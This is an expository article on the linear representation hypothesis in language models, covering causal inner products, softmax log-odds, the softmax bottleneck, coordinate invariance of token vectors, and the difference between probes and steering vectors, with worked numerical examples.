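# Causal inner products and the geometry of unembedding space

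## Token vectors, context vectors and the idea of a concept direction

A causal inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles among the vectors that a large language model stores for words. Under this rule, concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it names, are at right angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* while trying to clarify the popular belief that a human concept corresponds to a direction in a language model's internal space. In a talk that December, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) called the belief folk wisdom and said he had soon given up on deciding whether it was true because it was unclear what it meant.

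This belief is called the "linear representation hypothesis", and a lot of research now relies on it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, searched Google Scholar for the phrase and counted 11 new papers in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. By their classification, much of this work assumes the hypothesis to explain why simple linear tools should work.

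### How a model scores the next token

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. LLaMA-2, the family of Meta models that Park and colleagues used for most of their experiments, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens.

Two vectors go into each score, a vector being an ordered list of numbers. The *context vector* λ(x) represents the whole text x so far. The network computes it afresh for every text, as its last step before the output layer. The *token vector* γ(y) represents one possible next token y. The output layer stores one such vector for each vocabulary item, in a table that researchers call the unembedding matrix or output matrix, and these vectors stay the same whatever the text is. Both kinds have the same number of entries, d, which runs to thousands in models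 of this size. To score y as a continuation of x, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

λ(x)ᵀγ(y) = λ₁γ₁ + λ₂γ₂ + … + λ_dγ_d

With d = 2, a context vector of (0.5, 1) gives the token vector (4, 3) a score of 0.5·4 + 1·3 = 5 and the token vector (4, 1) a score of 3. The softmax function then turns the scores of all tokens into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities.

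"Embedding" usually means the vector that enters a model's bottom layer for each input word, or a word vector from an older system such as word2vec. Park and colleagues instead use it for λ(x), at the opposite end of the network, and call γ(y) the "unembedding". *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, similarly uses "context embedding" for λ(x) and "token unembedding" for γ(y). The vectors inside earlier layers differ from both, and Lee and colleagues stress that the theory of Park and colleagues covers only the final layer.

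λ(x) and γ(y) are both lists of d numbers, but they belong to separate spaces, which Veitch presents as the starting insight of the approach. The score always pairs one vector of each kind, so the model never compares two token vectors, such as those for "king" and "queen", when scoring. Defining the angle between two words, or between two concepts, therefore requires a rule from outside the score.

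### Directions and angles on graph paper

In a two-dimensional example, "man" could have the token vector (1, 1), "woman" (1, 3), "king" (4, 1) and "queen" (4, 3). On a graph, going from "man" to "woman" means moving two units up, and so does going from "king" to "queen". In symbols, γ(woman) − γ(man) = γ(queen) − γ(king) = (0, 2). A *direction* is a vector with its length disregarded, so (0, 2) and (0, 5) have the same direction, while (0, −2) has the opposite one. Here, up is the male-to-female direction and down is female-to-male.

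An *inner product*, written ⟨u, v⟩, is a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number. The familiar one is the dot product, which multiplies and adds in the same way as the model's score. An inner product determines lengths and angles. The length of u is the square root of ⟨u, u⟩, and the *cosine similarity* of u and v is ⟨u, v⟩ divided by the product of their lengths. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, −1 for opposite vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles, which are called *orthogonal*. The vector from "man" to "king" is (3, 0). Its dot product with the sex direction, (0, 2), is 0, so sex and royalty are orthogonal on this sheet.

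Sliding every point to the right by its own height moves "man" to (2, 1), "woman" to (4, 3), "king" to (5, 1) and "queen" to (7, 3). The steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are now both (2, 2), so they are still parallel. But the step from "man" to "king" is still (3, 0), and its cosine with (2, 2) is about 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. A different inner product, (a − b)(a′ − b′) + bb′ for vectors (a, b) and (a′, b′), restores the right angle. It is equivalent to undoing the slide and then computing the dot product. For (2, 2) and (3, 0) it gives 0·3 + 2·0 = 0.

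If the two male-to-female steps are parallel on one sheet, they are parallel on the other. Whether sex and royalty are orthogonal depends on the inner product, and Park and colleagues argue that training a model gives no reason to prefer one sheet to the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) draw a general lesson from such examples in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that the usual versions of the linear representation hypothesis do not themselves need an inner product, but that researchers introduce one when they use cosines as evidence for the hypothesis.

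### The word-analogy test

The four-word picture goes back to 2013, when Mikolov, Yih and Zweig examined word vectors from a recurrent neural network, an earlier kind of language model, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. Related pairs of words often differed by nearly the same vector, so that king − man + woman was close to the vector for "queen". To answer questions of the form "a is to a′ as b is to what?", they computed a′ − a + b and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. On questions about grammatical forms, their highest-dimensional vectors got 39.6 per cent right, compared with a small fraction of one per cent for guessing. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older technique they applied to the same text, got at most 16.5 per cent right.

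*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) showed that the analogy test made word vectors look better than they were. The standard procedure excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Rogers and colleagues removed this exclusion and ran 98,000 questions covering 40 kinds of relation. The nearest word was then most likely to be the one to which the difference between the other two is added. For king − man + woman, the typical answer is "king", because the difference between "man" and "woman" is usually too small to move the result away from "king". They also cite an earlier check by Linzen, in which accuracy without the exclusion fell to zero in 9 of the 15 categories of the most popular question set. Scores depend on the choice of questions as well. The best vectors from GloVe, a widely used system of the period,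 scored 75 per cent on that popular set and under 30 per cent on the broader one that Rogers and colleagues used.

This weakens the arithmetic more than the idea of a direction. Park and colleagues require only that the differences point the same way. The differences can vary in length, and adding one to a word's vector need not give the right word. But Rogers and colleagues also concluded that many relations between words are less regular than the king-and-queen diagram suggests, which does weaken the idea of a direction somewhat.

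*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why these differences are parallel in older word vectors, which are built from counts of how often words occur near each other. It models a word as a set of yes-or-no attributes (feminine or not, royal or not) and assumes that each attribute multiplies the chance of meeting the word near any other word by its own separate factor. "King" and "queen" differ in one attribute, and "man" and "woman" differ in the same one. So for any third word, the ratio between its rate near "king" and its rate near "queen" equals the ratio for "man" and "woman". Logarithms turn multiplied factors into added terms. If word vectors are built from the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than chance predicts, switching one attribute adds the same vector whatever the other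 attributes are, and the parallelogram is exact. In the model, the pattern survives even when the co-occurrences that make up an analogy are removed, as others had already observed in real text. On Wikipedia data, the logarithmic version did better than raw co-occurrence ratios, which fits the theory. Because the result is about count-based vectors, it gives a reason to expect parallel differences in a language model's output layer but doesn't prove that they exist there.

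### Three readings of "linear"

By 2023 researchers were using the word "linear" in at least three senses, and Park and colleagues separate them.

The *subspace* reading comes from the analogies. Under this reading, a concept is linear if the difference vectors of its word pairs all lie along one line, and that line represents the concept. Park and colleagues make this exact with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of tokens that differ only in the value of one concept, such as "king" and "queen".

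On the *measurement* reading, a concept is linear if a linear probe can detect it. A probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to the internal vectors of a large model. It computes a probability σ(βᵀλ + b) from a vector λ, where β is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ is an S-shaped function. To predict whether a text will continue in English or in French, researchers collect context vectors from texts of each kind, fit β and b, and then test the probe on new texts.

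Under the *intervention* reading, a concept is linear if adding some vector v to the model's internal state changes that concept and no others. Researchers call this steering. The model continues from λ(x) + αv instead of λ(x), where α sets the strength of the change. An ideal English-to-French vector would make the next word French without changing its meaning.

Word vectors can encode a relation without representing it as one constant offset between words. Rogers and colleagues report that Drozd and others found relations that analogy arithmetic missed but that a supervised method could recover from the same vectors.

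Measuring a concept and changing it can also require different vectors. In code, a probe and a steering vector are both arrays of d numbers, but a probe multiplies the context vector and a steering vector adds to it. Similarly, when the unit changes from kilograms to pounds, a weight becomes a larger number and a price per unit of weight becomes a smaller one, while the bill stays the same. Yao and colleagues point out that displacements, such as steering vectors, and probes transform by different rules under a change of coordinates, and that only an inner product can convert one into the other. Researchers nevertheless often add a probe's weights to the internal state as if they were a steering vector. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, tried this on Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, with a probe for the change from a plain verb to its third-person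 form. The added weights did favour forms like "maintains", but along the way they also pushed probability onto unrelated tokens such as "to". *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a worse mismatch, with directions that detect a concept correctly but suppress it when used for steering.

### Two questions and an order of work

Park and colleagues ask what "linear representation" means, given that its existing interpretations have no evident connection, and which inner product makes it meaningful to take a cosine between two concepts or project a vector onto a concept. They prove that a concept's direction among the token vectors acts as a probe on context vectors, and that a matching direction among the context vectors acts as a steering vector. The causal inner product converts the token-vector direction into the steering vector. In his talk, Veitch made the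 bolder claim that all the notions of "linear" collapse into one under a suitable inner product. Critics have since disputed how much the resulting right angles prove about what a model has learned.

Someone who wants to apply or judge the method has to follow roughly this order. They first need to understand what the output layer can express and why training does not fix the angles between token vectors. They then collect word pairs for each concept, derive an inner product from the requirement that independent concepts be orthogonal, and estimate it from token vectors, which are very unevenly spread. They use the result to read a concept from a context vector and to steer the output. Next, they check the predicted right angles in real models and find out how many would appear by chance. These steps should come before asking whether the geometry extends to categories and hierarchies, whether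 it carries over to hidden layers, and how much the evidence supports.

Park and colleagues estimate their inner product from a model's output matrix, which companies do not release for models offered only through a website or programming interface. The published tests therefore use open-weight models, whose developers release the trained parameters. Park and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and made some comparisons on Google's Gemma. The 2026 experiments of Park, Nief and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2, an open model that matches images with captions. Closed models are rare in the wider literature as well. A table in the survey by Lee and colleagues lists the models in which researchers have looked for linear representations, and the only closed one is Claude 3 Sonnet, which researchers at its developer, Anthropic, studied.

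## What the output layer can express

Softmax works in two steps. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the total, so that they add up to 1:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y′)) over all tokens y′

Because of Z(x), the probability of one token depends on the vectors of all the others. The ratio of two probabilities does not.

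### Why the normalising sum cancels

For two tokens y₁ and y₀ that could follow the same text x, the logarithm of each probability is a score minus the logarithm of the sum:

log P(y₁ | x) = λ(x)ᵀγ(y₁) − log Z(x)

log P(y₀ | x) = λ(x)ᵀγ(y₀) − log Z(x)

The last term is the same in both lines, so subtracting the second line from the first removes it:

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

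The left side is the *log-odds* of y₁ against y₀. It is a linear function of the context vector, which is why researchers call the output layer log-linear, and it depends on the token vectors only through their difference. The geometry of concept directions is based on this formula.

With the context vector (0.5, 1), the graph-paper words "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" have scores of 1.5, 3.5, 3 and 5. If these four were the whole vocabulary, softmax would give them probabilities of about 2, 16, 10 and 72 per cent. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are 5 − 3 = 2, so "queen" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. The dot product of the context vector and the difference vector (0, 2) gives the same log-odds, as 0.5·0 + 1·2 = 2. Adding a fifth word with the same score as "queen" would lower the probability of "queen" to 42 per cent and that of "king" to under 6 per cent, but "queen" would still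 be 7.4 times as likely as "king".

"Woman" is also 7.4 times as likely as "man", because their unembedding vectors differ by the same vector. Adding a vector v to the context vector changes the log-odds of any token y₁ against any token y₀ by vᵀ(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), regardless of the text. Here v = (0, 1) would raise both log-odds from 2 to 4.

### The softmax bottleneck

The scores form a table with one row for every possible text and one column for every token. Each row is λ₁ times the list of the first entries of all the token vectors, plus λ₂ times the list of their second entries, and so on up to d. Every row is therefore a weighted sum of the same d lists, so the table has *rank* at most d. Rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts log Z(x) from every cell of a row, which can add one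 more list, made up entirely of ones. The table of log-probabilities therefore has rank at most d + 1.

LLaMA-2-7B has a vocabulary of V = 32,000 tokens and a width of d = 4,096, so its table of log-probabilities has 32,000 columns but a rank of at most 4,097. An arbitrary distribution over 32,000 tokens has 31,999 free log-odds, one for each token other than a fixed reference token, but the context vector sets them with only 4,096 numbers. At least 27,903 independent linear equations between the log-odds must therefore hold after every text. The graph-paper example has three free log-odds and two numbers to set them, which leaves one equation, in which the odds of "queen" against "king" equal the odds of "woman" against "man". In a model of realistic width, a typical equation involves thousands of tokens and has no such interpretation.

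Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They proved that if a language's true log-probabilities form a table of rank above d + 1, no softmax model of width d can match the language, however powerful the network below the output layer. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so they could only argue that the rank is high. For example, "north" is often followed by "korea" in an article on international politics, but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history. They doubted that a few hundred basic patterns could produce all such dependence on context.

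*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* proposed a mixture of softmaxes. The model computes several context vectors from the text, applies softmax to each, and averages the resulting distributions with weights that depend on the text. The logarithm of an average is not a weighted sum of the original scores, so the model's width no longer limits the rank of the table of log-probabilities. On Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, with a vocabulary of 10,000, an ordinary softmax model of width 400 produced a table of rank 400, and a mixture model of width 280 produced one of rank 9,981. As the number of softmaxes rose from 3 to 15, the rank rose and the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 58.62 to 55.97. Training took two to three times as long. The mixture did not improve models that predict single characters, as expected from the theory, because their vocabulary is small enough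 for rank not to matter.

Later work weakened the link between rank and quality. Parthiban and colleagues (2021), in *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, found that rank is not enough to explain the mixture's gains, as cited by Chang and McCallum (2022) in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*. In Chang and McCallum's tests on GPT-2 Small, a mixture of three softmaxes lowered perplexity on web text only from 18.72 to 18.63. A mixture would also break the log-odds formula, since the log-odds would no longer be linear in one context vector. Developers have mostly kept the single softmax, which *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes as the standard output layer.

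### Which predictions are out of reach

Rank alone is little help in identifying which predictions a model gets wrong. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) found one concrete failure in *Stolen Probability*. Suppose a fifth word sits at (2, 2) on the graph paper, inside the rectangle formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". Its vector is a weighted average of the four corners, so for any context vector its score is the same weighted average of their scores. An average is never higher than its largest input, so no text can make the fifth word the single most likely one.

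In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) wrote an exact test for tokens that can never get the highest probability, and ran it on 7 language models and 143 translation models. They found such tokens in 13 of the translation models and none of the language models. These tokens were rare and mostly noise.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, proved that a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision and for any vocabulary size V. If all the token vectors lie on a circle, a context vector that points at one of them makes that token the most likely, and lengthening the context vector raises the token's probability smoothly from 1/V towards 1. The next most likely tokens are always its neighbours on the circle, so this arrangement cannot choose them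 independently. But Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, derived bounds showing that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens. They question whether the bottleneck limits large models much.

Outsiders can detect the limit that a model's width, d, places on its outputs. If they build a table of the log-odds of all tokens, with one row per prompt, then once they have d independent rows, every further row is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent rows therefore gives the width. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) credits Finlayson and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues with showing in 2024 that models leak this information even when users can reach them only through a programming interface. According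 to *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, an online account of the work by Finlayson and colleagues, the leak is worse when the interface returns token probabilities and lets users bias the model towards chosen tokens. Factorising the table would also yield the differences between token vectors, but only up to a linear change of coordinates, which training does not determine either.

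### "King" or "woman"

The parallel differences that define a concept direction prevent the output layer from expressing some next-word distributions, however wide the model is. Chang and McCallum use a sentence in which a jester debates whether to bow first to the woman or to the king, and which stops just before his choice. The two most likely next words should be "woman" and "king", so "king" must be more likely than "queen", and "woman" more likely than "man". By the log-odds formula, λᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)) must then be negative and λᵀ(γ(woman) − γ(man)) positive. This is impossible if the two differences point in the same direction, even if their lengths differ, and a shared direction is all that Park and colleagues require of a concept.

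Parallelograms in real models are only approximate, which loosens the constraint. Chang and McCallum work out an example in which the four vectors miss an exact parallelogram by a vector of length 0.01 and context vectors have a length of at most 20. The sum of the scores of "king" and "woman" can then exceed the sum for "queen" and "man" by at most 0.2. That is 0.1 per word, or a factor of about 1.1 in probability.

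When the vectors of four tokens form a parallelogram, a softmax output layer cannot rank the words at two opposite corners above both of the others. One study tested whether this limits trained models, using sets of four words from a standard list of analogies to build sentences that called for one of two named words. It fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on 122,000 of these sentences with the token vectors fixed, then tested it on word pairs not seen in training. When the two candidates were at opposite corners, like "king" and "woman", ordinary softmax had a perplexity of 2.30 on the validation set and a mixture of three softmaxes had 1.75. For adjacent corners, like "king" and "queen", the perplexities were 2.11 and 1.87. After a sentence that offered a choice between Paris and Germany, the softmax model gave "Paris" a probability of 89 per cent and ranked "France", which the sentence did not mention,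 above "Germany".

The sentences are artificial, and the mixture also helped with adjacent corners, so the parallelogram does not explain the whole gap. But the geometry predicts the larger gap on the diagonals. Real text contains sentences like the jester's, and a model with perfectly parallel male-to-female differences cannot fit them. This is a reason to expect concept directions in trained models to be approximate.

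### At most d right angles

The width also means that at most d concepts can be at right angles to one another, because concept directions lie in a space of d dimensions. The "+ 1" in the rank bound doesn't raise this limit, because it comes from the normalising sum, which cancels from every difference of token vectors.

A d-dimensional space holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions, whichever inner product is used. Suppose the directions v₁, …, v_k are mutually orthogonal and c₁v₁ + … + c_kv_k = 0. Taking the inner product of this sum with v₁ leaves only c₁⟨v₁, v₁⟩ = 0, so c₁ must be zero, and the same goes for the other weights. The directions are therefore linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space holds at most d linearly independent vectors. In two dimensions, for example, a suitable inner product can make the directions for sex and royalty orthogonal as long as they are not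 parallel, but no inner product can make a third direction, for language, orthogonal to both.

LLaMA-2-7B's representation space has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 concepts can all be causally separable from one another. Park and colleagues assume a full set of this size, with directions that span the space, when they derive a formula for their inner product. Any further concept separable from all of these would need a direction orthogonal to the whole space, and only the zero vector meets that condition. Their experiments used 27 concepts, so the limit did not affect the tests. It does affect the hypothesis as a general claim about language, because a language surely has more than a few thousand ways for words to differ.

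The output layer can express more concepts than it has dimensions in two ways. First, concepts that are not separable can share dimensions. If English-to-French and French-to-German each have a direction, and the differences between translations are the same for every word, then English-to-German is the sum of the two, so the three concepts occupy two dimensions. Second, directions can be nearly orthogonal instead of exactly orthogonal. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for far more than 4,096 directions whose cosines with one another are small.

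Near-orthogonality limits how precisely a vector can steer the output. A vector that changes only the sex of the next word must leave the log-odds unchanged for every separable concept. By the log-odds formula, each such concept imposes one linear equation on the vector. In a 4,096-dimensional space, 4,095 independent equations leave a single line of solutions. One more leaves only the zero vector, so every steering vector then has some side effect.

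### What depends on training

The results so far on log-odds, rank and right angles follow from the form of the output layer, so they would also hold for a model with random parameters. But that form does not guarantee that concept directions exist. In a model with random token vectors, the vector from "man" to "woman" would have no particular relation to the vector from "king" to "queen".

The formula does show what it would take to make them parallel. Suppose that in real text the odds of "queen" against "king" equalled the odds of "woman" against "man" after every text x, and that a model had learned these odds exactly. Then

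λ(x)ᵀ[(γ(queen) − γ(king)) − (γ(woman) − γ(man))] = 0

for every x. If the context vectors vary enough to span all d dimensions, only the zero vector satisfies this, so the two steps must be equal. Parallel differences thus need a regularity in the language, a model that has learned it, and varied context vectors. Chang and McCallum argue that training supplies roughly these conditions. It moves a token's vector towards the context vectors of the texts that the token follows and away from the others, and texts that favour "queen" over "king" tend to favour "woman" over "man" to a similar degree. The explanation that Korchinski and colleagues gave for count-based word vectors relies on a similar regularity. The jester's sentence is an exception to it.

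Training may fail to find a pattern that the output layer can express. When a model makes an error, the correction is a list of V numbers, one per token, and the output layer compresses it to d numbers before it reaches the rest of the network. In five families of open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, Godey and Artzi measured that this step removes 95 to 99 per cent of the correction's norm. They also trained a small model of width 576 on an artificial language in which every text is one symbol repeated. A width of 2 is enough to express this language perfectly, and the model learned it when the vocabulary was small. With 131,072 symbols, it failed at every learning rate they tried, although each symbol appeared about 300 times in the training data.

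## Why training does not fix the angles between token vectors

Two concepts can each have a clear direction among a model's token vectors without a definite angle between those directions. Training adjusts a language model only through its next-token probabilities, and infinitely many sets of context and token vectors give exactly the same probabilities. The directions for sex and language are at right angles in some of these sets and nearly parallel in others.

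### A change of coordinates that leaves the outputs alone

Take any invertible d × d matrix A, which is a linear change of coordinates that another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Take also any fixed vector β. Replace every token vector γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β and every context vector λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹. The new score of token y after text x is

(A⁻ᵀλ(x))ᵀ(Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹Aγ(y) + λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β = λ(x)ᵀγ(y) + λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β

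The first term on the right is the old score. The second doesn't depend on y, so it raises the scores of all tokens by the same amount, and softmax cancels it. The next-token probabilities after every text therefore stay the same, and so does the training loss, which depends only on them. Park and colleagues use this argument to show that training does not identify an inner product, and later work such as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* starts from the same fact.

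In a two-dimensional example, "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" is at (2, 0), and their French translations "roi" and "reine" are at (1, 1) and (3, 1). The male-to-female direction is (2, 0) in both languages, and the English-to-French direction is (1, 1) for both words. The cosine between these directions is 2 / (2·√2) ≈ 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. The matrix A with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) subtracts each token vector's second coordinate from its first. The inverse transpose of A takes the context vector (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 1.5).

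| Word | Old token vector | Old score | New token vector | New score | Probability, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 5% |
| queen | (2, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | 13% |
| roi | (1, 1) | 1.5 | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 22% |
| reine | (3, 1) | 2.5 | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 60% |

The sex direction is still (2, 0), but the language direction is now (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. Both versions of the model produce the same outputs.

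If two directions are not parallel, we can choose A to make the angle between them any value strictly between 0 and 180 degrees. A single A can also make d linearly independent directions all orthogonal to each other. So finding a coordinate system in which up to d independent concept directions are orthogonal is not evidence about the model, because such a system always exists.

Cosines between the token vectors themselves are even less stable, because β changes them as well. In the new coordinates, "queen" and "roi" have a cosine of 0. Adding (10, 10) to every token vector raises it to 0.99 without changing the probabilities.

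### What every version has in common

The dot product of a context vector with the difference between two token vectors is the log-odds of the two tokens. It is the same in all versions because β drops out of the difference and A⁻¹ cancels A.

The change of coordinates also preserves parallelism. If one difference vector is c times another, it is still c times the other afterward. So the choice of coordinates doesn't affect whether "queen" − "king" points the same way as "reine" − "roi" or, if so, how many times longer it is. It doesn't affect rank or linear dependence in general either.

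A permitted change of coordinates can alter distances and nearest neighbours. In the new coordinates, "king" is 1 unit from "roi" and 2 units from "queen". Multiplying the second coordinate of every vector by 3, which is another permitted change, moves "roi" 3 units away and makes "queen" the nearest word. This affects the word-analogy test, which looks for the word closest to king − man + woman. If that point equals "queen" exactly, it does so in all permitted coordinates. Otherwise, the closest word can depend on the coordinates.

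Yao and colleagues sort the quantities that researchers often report by the largest set of coordinate changes that preserves them:

| Coordinate changes | Quantities they preserve |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Rank, span, whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, plus a shift | The above, and also cosines between directions, right angles, leading principal components and nearest neighbours |
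| Rotations and reflections, plus a shift | All of the above, and also lengths, distances and the size of a steering step |

None of the changes in the top row affects the output layer's probabilities, so of the quantities in the table, only those in that row can be properties of the probabilities alone.

### Probes and steering vectors change differently

A steering vector v is a difference between two context vectors, so when λ becomes A⁻ᵀλ, v must become A⁻ᵀv to have the same effect. A probe with weights w computes wᵀλ, which stays the same only if w becomes Aw. Probe weights therefore change like differences between token vectors, which fits the finding that a concept's direction among the token vectors acts as a probe.

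Suppose a researcher uses the probe for sex in the four-word example, (2, 0), as a steering vector. In the original coordinates, adding it to the context vector raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by (2, 0)·(2, 0) = 4. It also raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by (2, 0)·(1, 1) = 2, so the output shifts towards French. In the new coordinates the probe is still (2, 0), and adding it still raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 4, but it raises those of "roi" against "king" by (2, 0)·(0, 1) = 0. The same procedure therefore has different effects on two models with identical outputs. In the original coordinates, the vector that changes sex without changing language is (2, −2).

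The matrix of an inner product converts a probe into a steering vector. Taking dot products after transforming vectors by A is the same as using the inner product ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv in the original coordinates, with M = AᵀA, because (Au)ᵀ(Av) = uᵀAᵀAv. Choosing coordinates in which to take cosines therefore amounts to choosing an inner product. Here M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and multiplying the probe (2, 0) by M gives (2, −2), the correct steering vector.

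Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, without a choice of inner product, no rule can turn every probe w into a useful steering vector v and work the same way in all coordinate systems. Many changes of coordinates stretch or shear the space of context vectors but leave w unchanged. The rule would have to return the same v after each of these changes, because its input is the same. But for every nonzero v, at least one of these changes moves v, so the rule can only return the zero vector. Once a researcher fixes an inner product, the conversion works under rotations and reflections. It also works under uniform scaling if only the direction of the steering vector matters.

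### When nothing else is free

Training leaves A and β undetermined, and under certain conditions it leaves nothing else undetermined. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for a broad family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. If two models give the same probabilities, their log-odds agree, so for any two tokens

λ′(x)ᵀ(γ′(y₁) − γ′(y₀)) = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

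The difference vectors of d chosen token pairs form the columns of two matrices, L′ for one model and L for the other. The d equations then become L′ᵀλ′(x) = Lᵀλ(x). If L′ and L are both invertible, λ′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀλ(x). The matrix (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every text, so the two models' context vectors differ only by an invertible linear map.

The proof requires d linearly independent token differences, called the *diversity condition*. This takes at least d + 1 tokens, and LLaMA-2-7B has almost eight times that many. Roeder and colleagues consider the assumption mild because randomly drawn vectors satisfy it with probability one. The theorem also assumes that the two models match exactly, which in practice would take unlimited data and complete convergence.

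To see how closely real models approach this ideal, they ran about 2,000 sentences through the four released sizes of GPT-2 and measured how well linear maps could align the models' internal vectors. The last layers aligned much better than three earlier layers, as the theorem suggests. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models, though, because their widths and outputs differ. The alignment measure, SVCCA, also first discards the directions with the least variance, and Yao and colleagues point out that a general linear map can change which directions those are. The comparison therefore supports only a rough similarity between last layers, a weaker claim than the theorem's.

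Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, dropped the diversity condition and the requirement of equal widths. They proved that two models give the same probabilities if and only if an invertible linear map connects the parts of their vectors that contribute to the scores. The remaining parts can differ in any way. For example, if context vectors fill three dimensions but all token differences lie in a plane, the component of λ(x) at right angles to that plane never affects a probability, so another model with the same outputs could distort it non-linearly.

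Marconato and colleagues show that two token differences are parallel, within the part of the space that matters, exactly when the log-odds of one pair are a constant multiple of the log-odds of the other after every text. In principle, someone could test this using only a model's outputs. A similar result covers other linear properties. For example, appending the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text may change its context vector by one fixed linear rule, as far as the relevant answers are concerned. Under suitable conditions, such a property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. Cosine, however, can differ between models with the same output probabilities, as in the four-word example, where it is 0.71 in one version and 0 in another.

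Marconato and colleagues also list reasons trained models may not meet the assumptions. A model of fixed width may be unable to express the true distribution of text, and softmax gives some probability to every sequence, including those that never occur. Two models that fail to match the true distribution in different ways need not be linearly related.

### Naming the equivalence group

In September 2026, Yao and colleagues drew a general rule from this kind of freedom. They argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in what they treat as the same representation. Each claim should therefore name its *equivalence group*, the set of coordinate changes that only redescribe the representation. It should also name the kind of object it is about, such as a displacement or a probe, the procedure that produces the object, and the property the object is supposed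 to have. That property must hold in every coordinate system the group connects. The group must also include every coordinate change that the model's architecture allows without changing what the model computes, so researchers can't avoid the problem by declaring that only rotations count.

The claim that male-to-female differences are parallel applies to all models with the same outputs, but the claim that sex and language are orthogonal does so only if it specifies an inner product. Yao and colleagues find that published work often leaves such choices unstated. A study by Arditi and others of how models refuse requests adds a vector at its full length in one experiment, and in another scales the same vector to unit length and removes that direction from the model's internal state. Both interventions work, and the study reports them as evidence for a single "refusal direction", although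 the vector's length matters only in the first.

A clear practical example comes from attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. The model takes the dot product of a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier one, so multiplying every key by an invertible matrix A and every query by A⁻ᵀ leaves the results unchanged. The position encodings common in current models restrict the choice of A but don't remove this freedom. KeyDiff saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarity, so it could delete different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues instead define the distance between two keys as the average squared change in the attention score when one replaces the other, which is the same in every coordinate system.

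The counterpart at the output layer would be the average squared log-odds between two tokens over many texts. It defines an inner product on token differences whose values stay the same whatever A is. The inner product that Park and colleagues build from the covariance of the token vectors also has this property. Requiring an inner product to be independent of the coordinates therefore rules out the plain dot product but leaves more than one possible replacement.

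### Whether training favours some coordinates

A trained model has one particular set of weights, so the cosines between its token vectors have definite values. The loss function does not determine these values, but they might still carry information if training reliably ended up in similar coordinates. Several parts of real training do treat equivalent coordinates differently.

With gradient descent, each training example moves a token vector by a multiple of the context vector λ(x). After a change of coordinates by A, the step is a multiple of A⁻ᵀλ(x), or of (AᵀA)⁻¹λ(x) in the original coordinates. Two equivalent starting points therefore generally lead to different models, unless A is a rotation or reflection, for which AᵀA is the identity matrix. Gradient descent also adds context vectors to token vectors, which the model never does when it computes a score, so the plain dot product has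 a role in training that it doesn't have in the finished model. Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, scales the step for each coordinate separately, so even a rotation changes the path of training.

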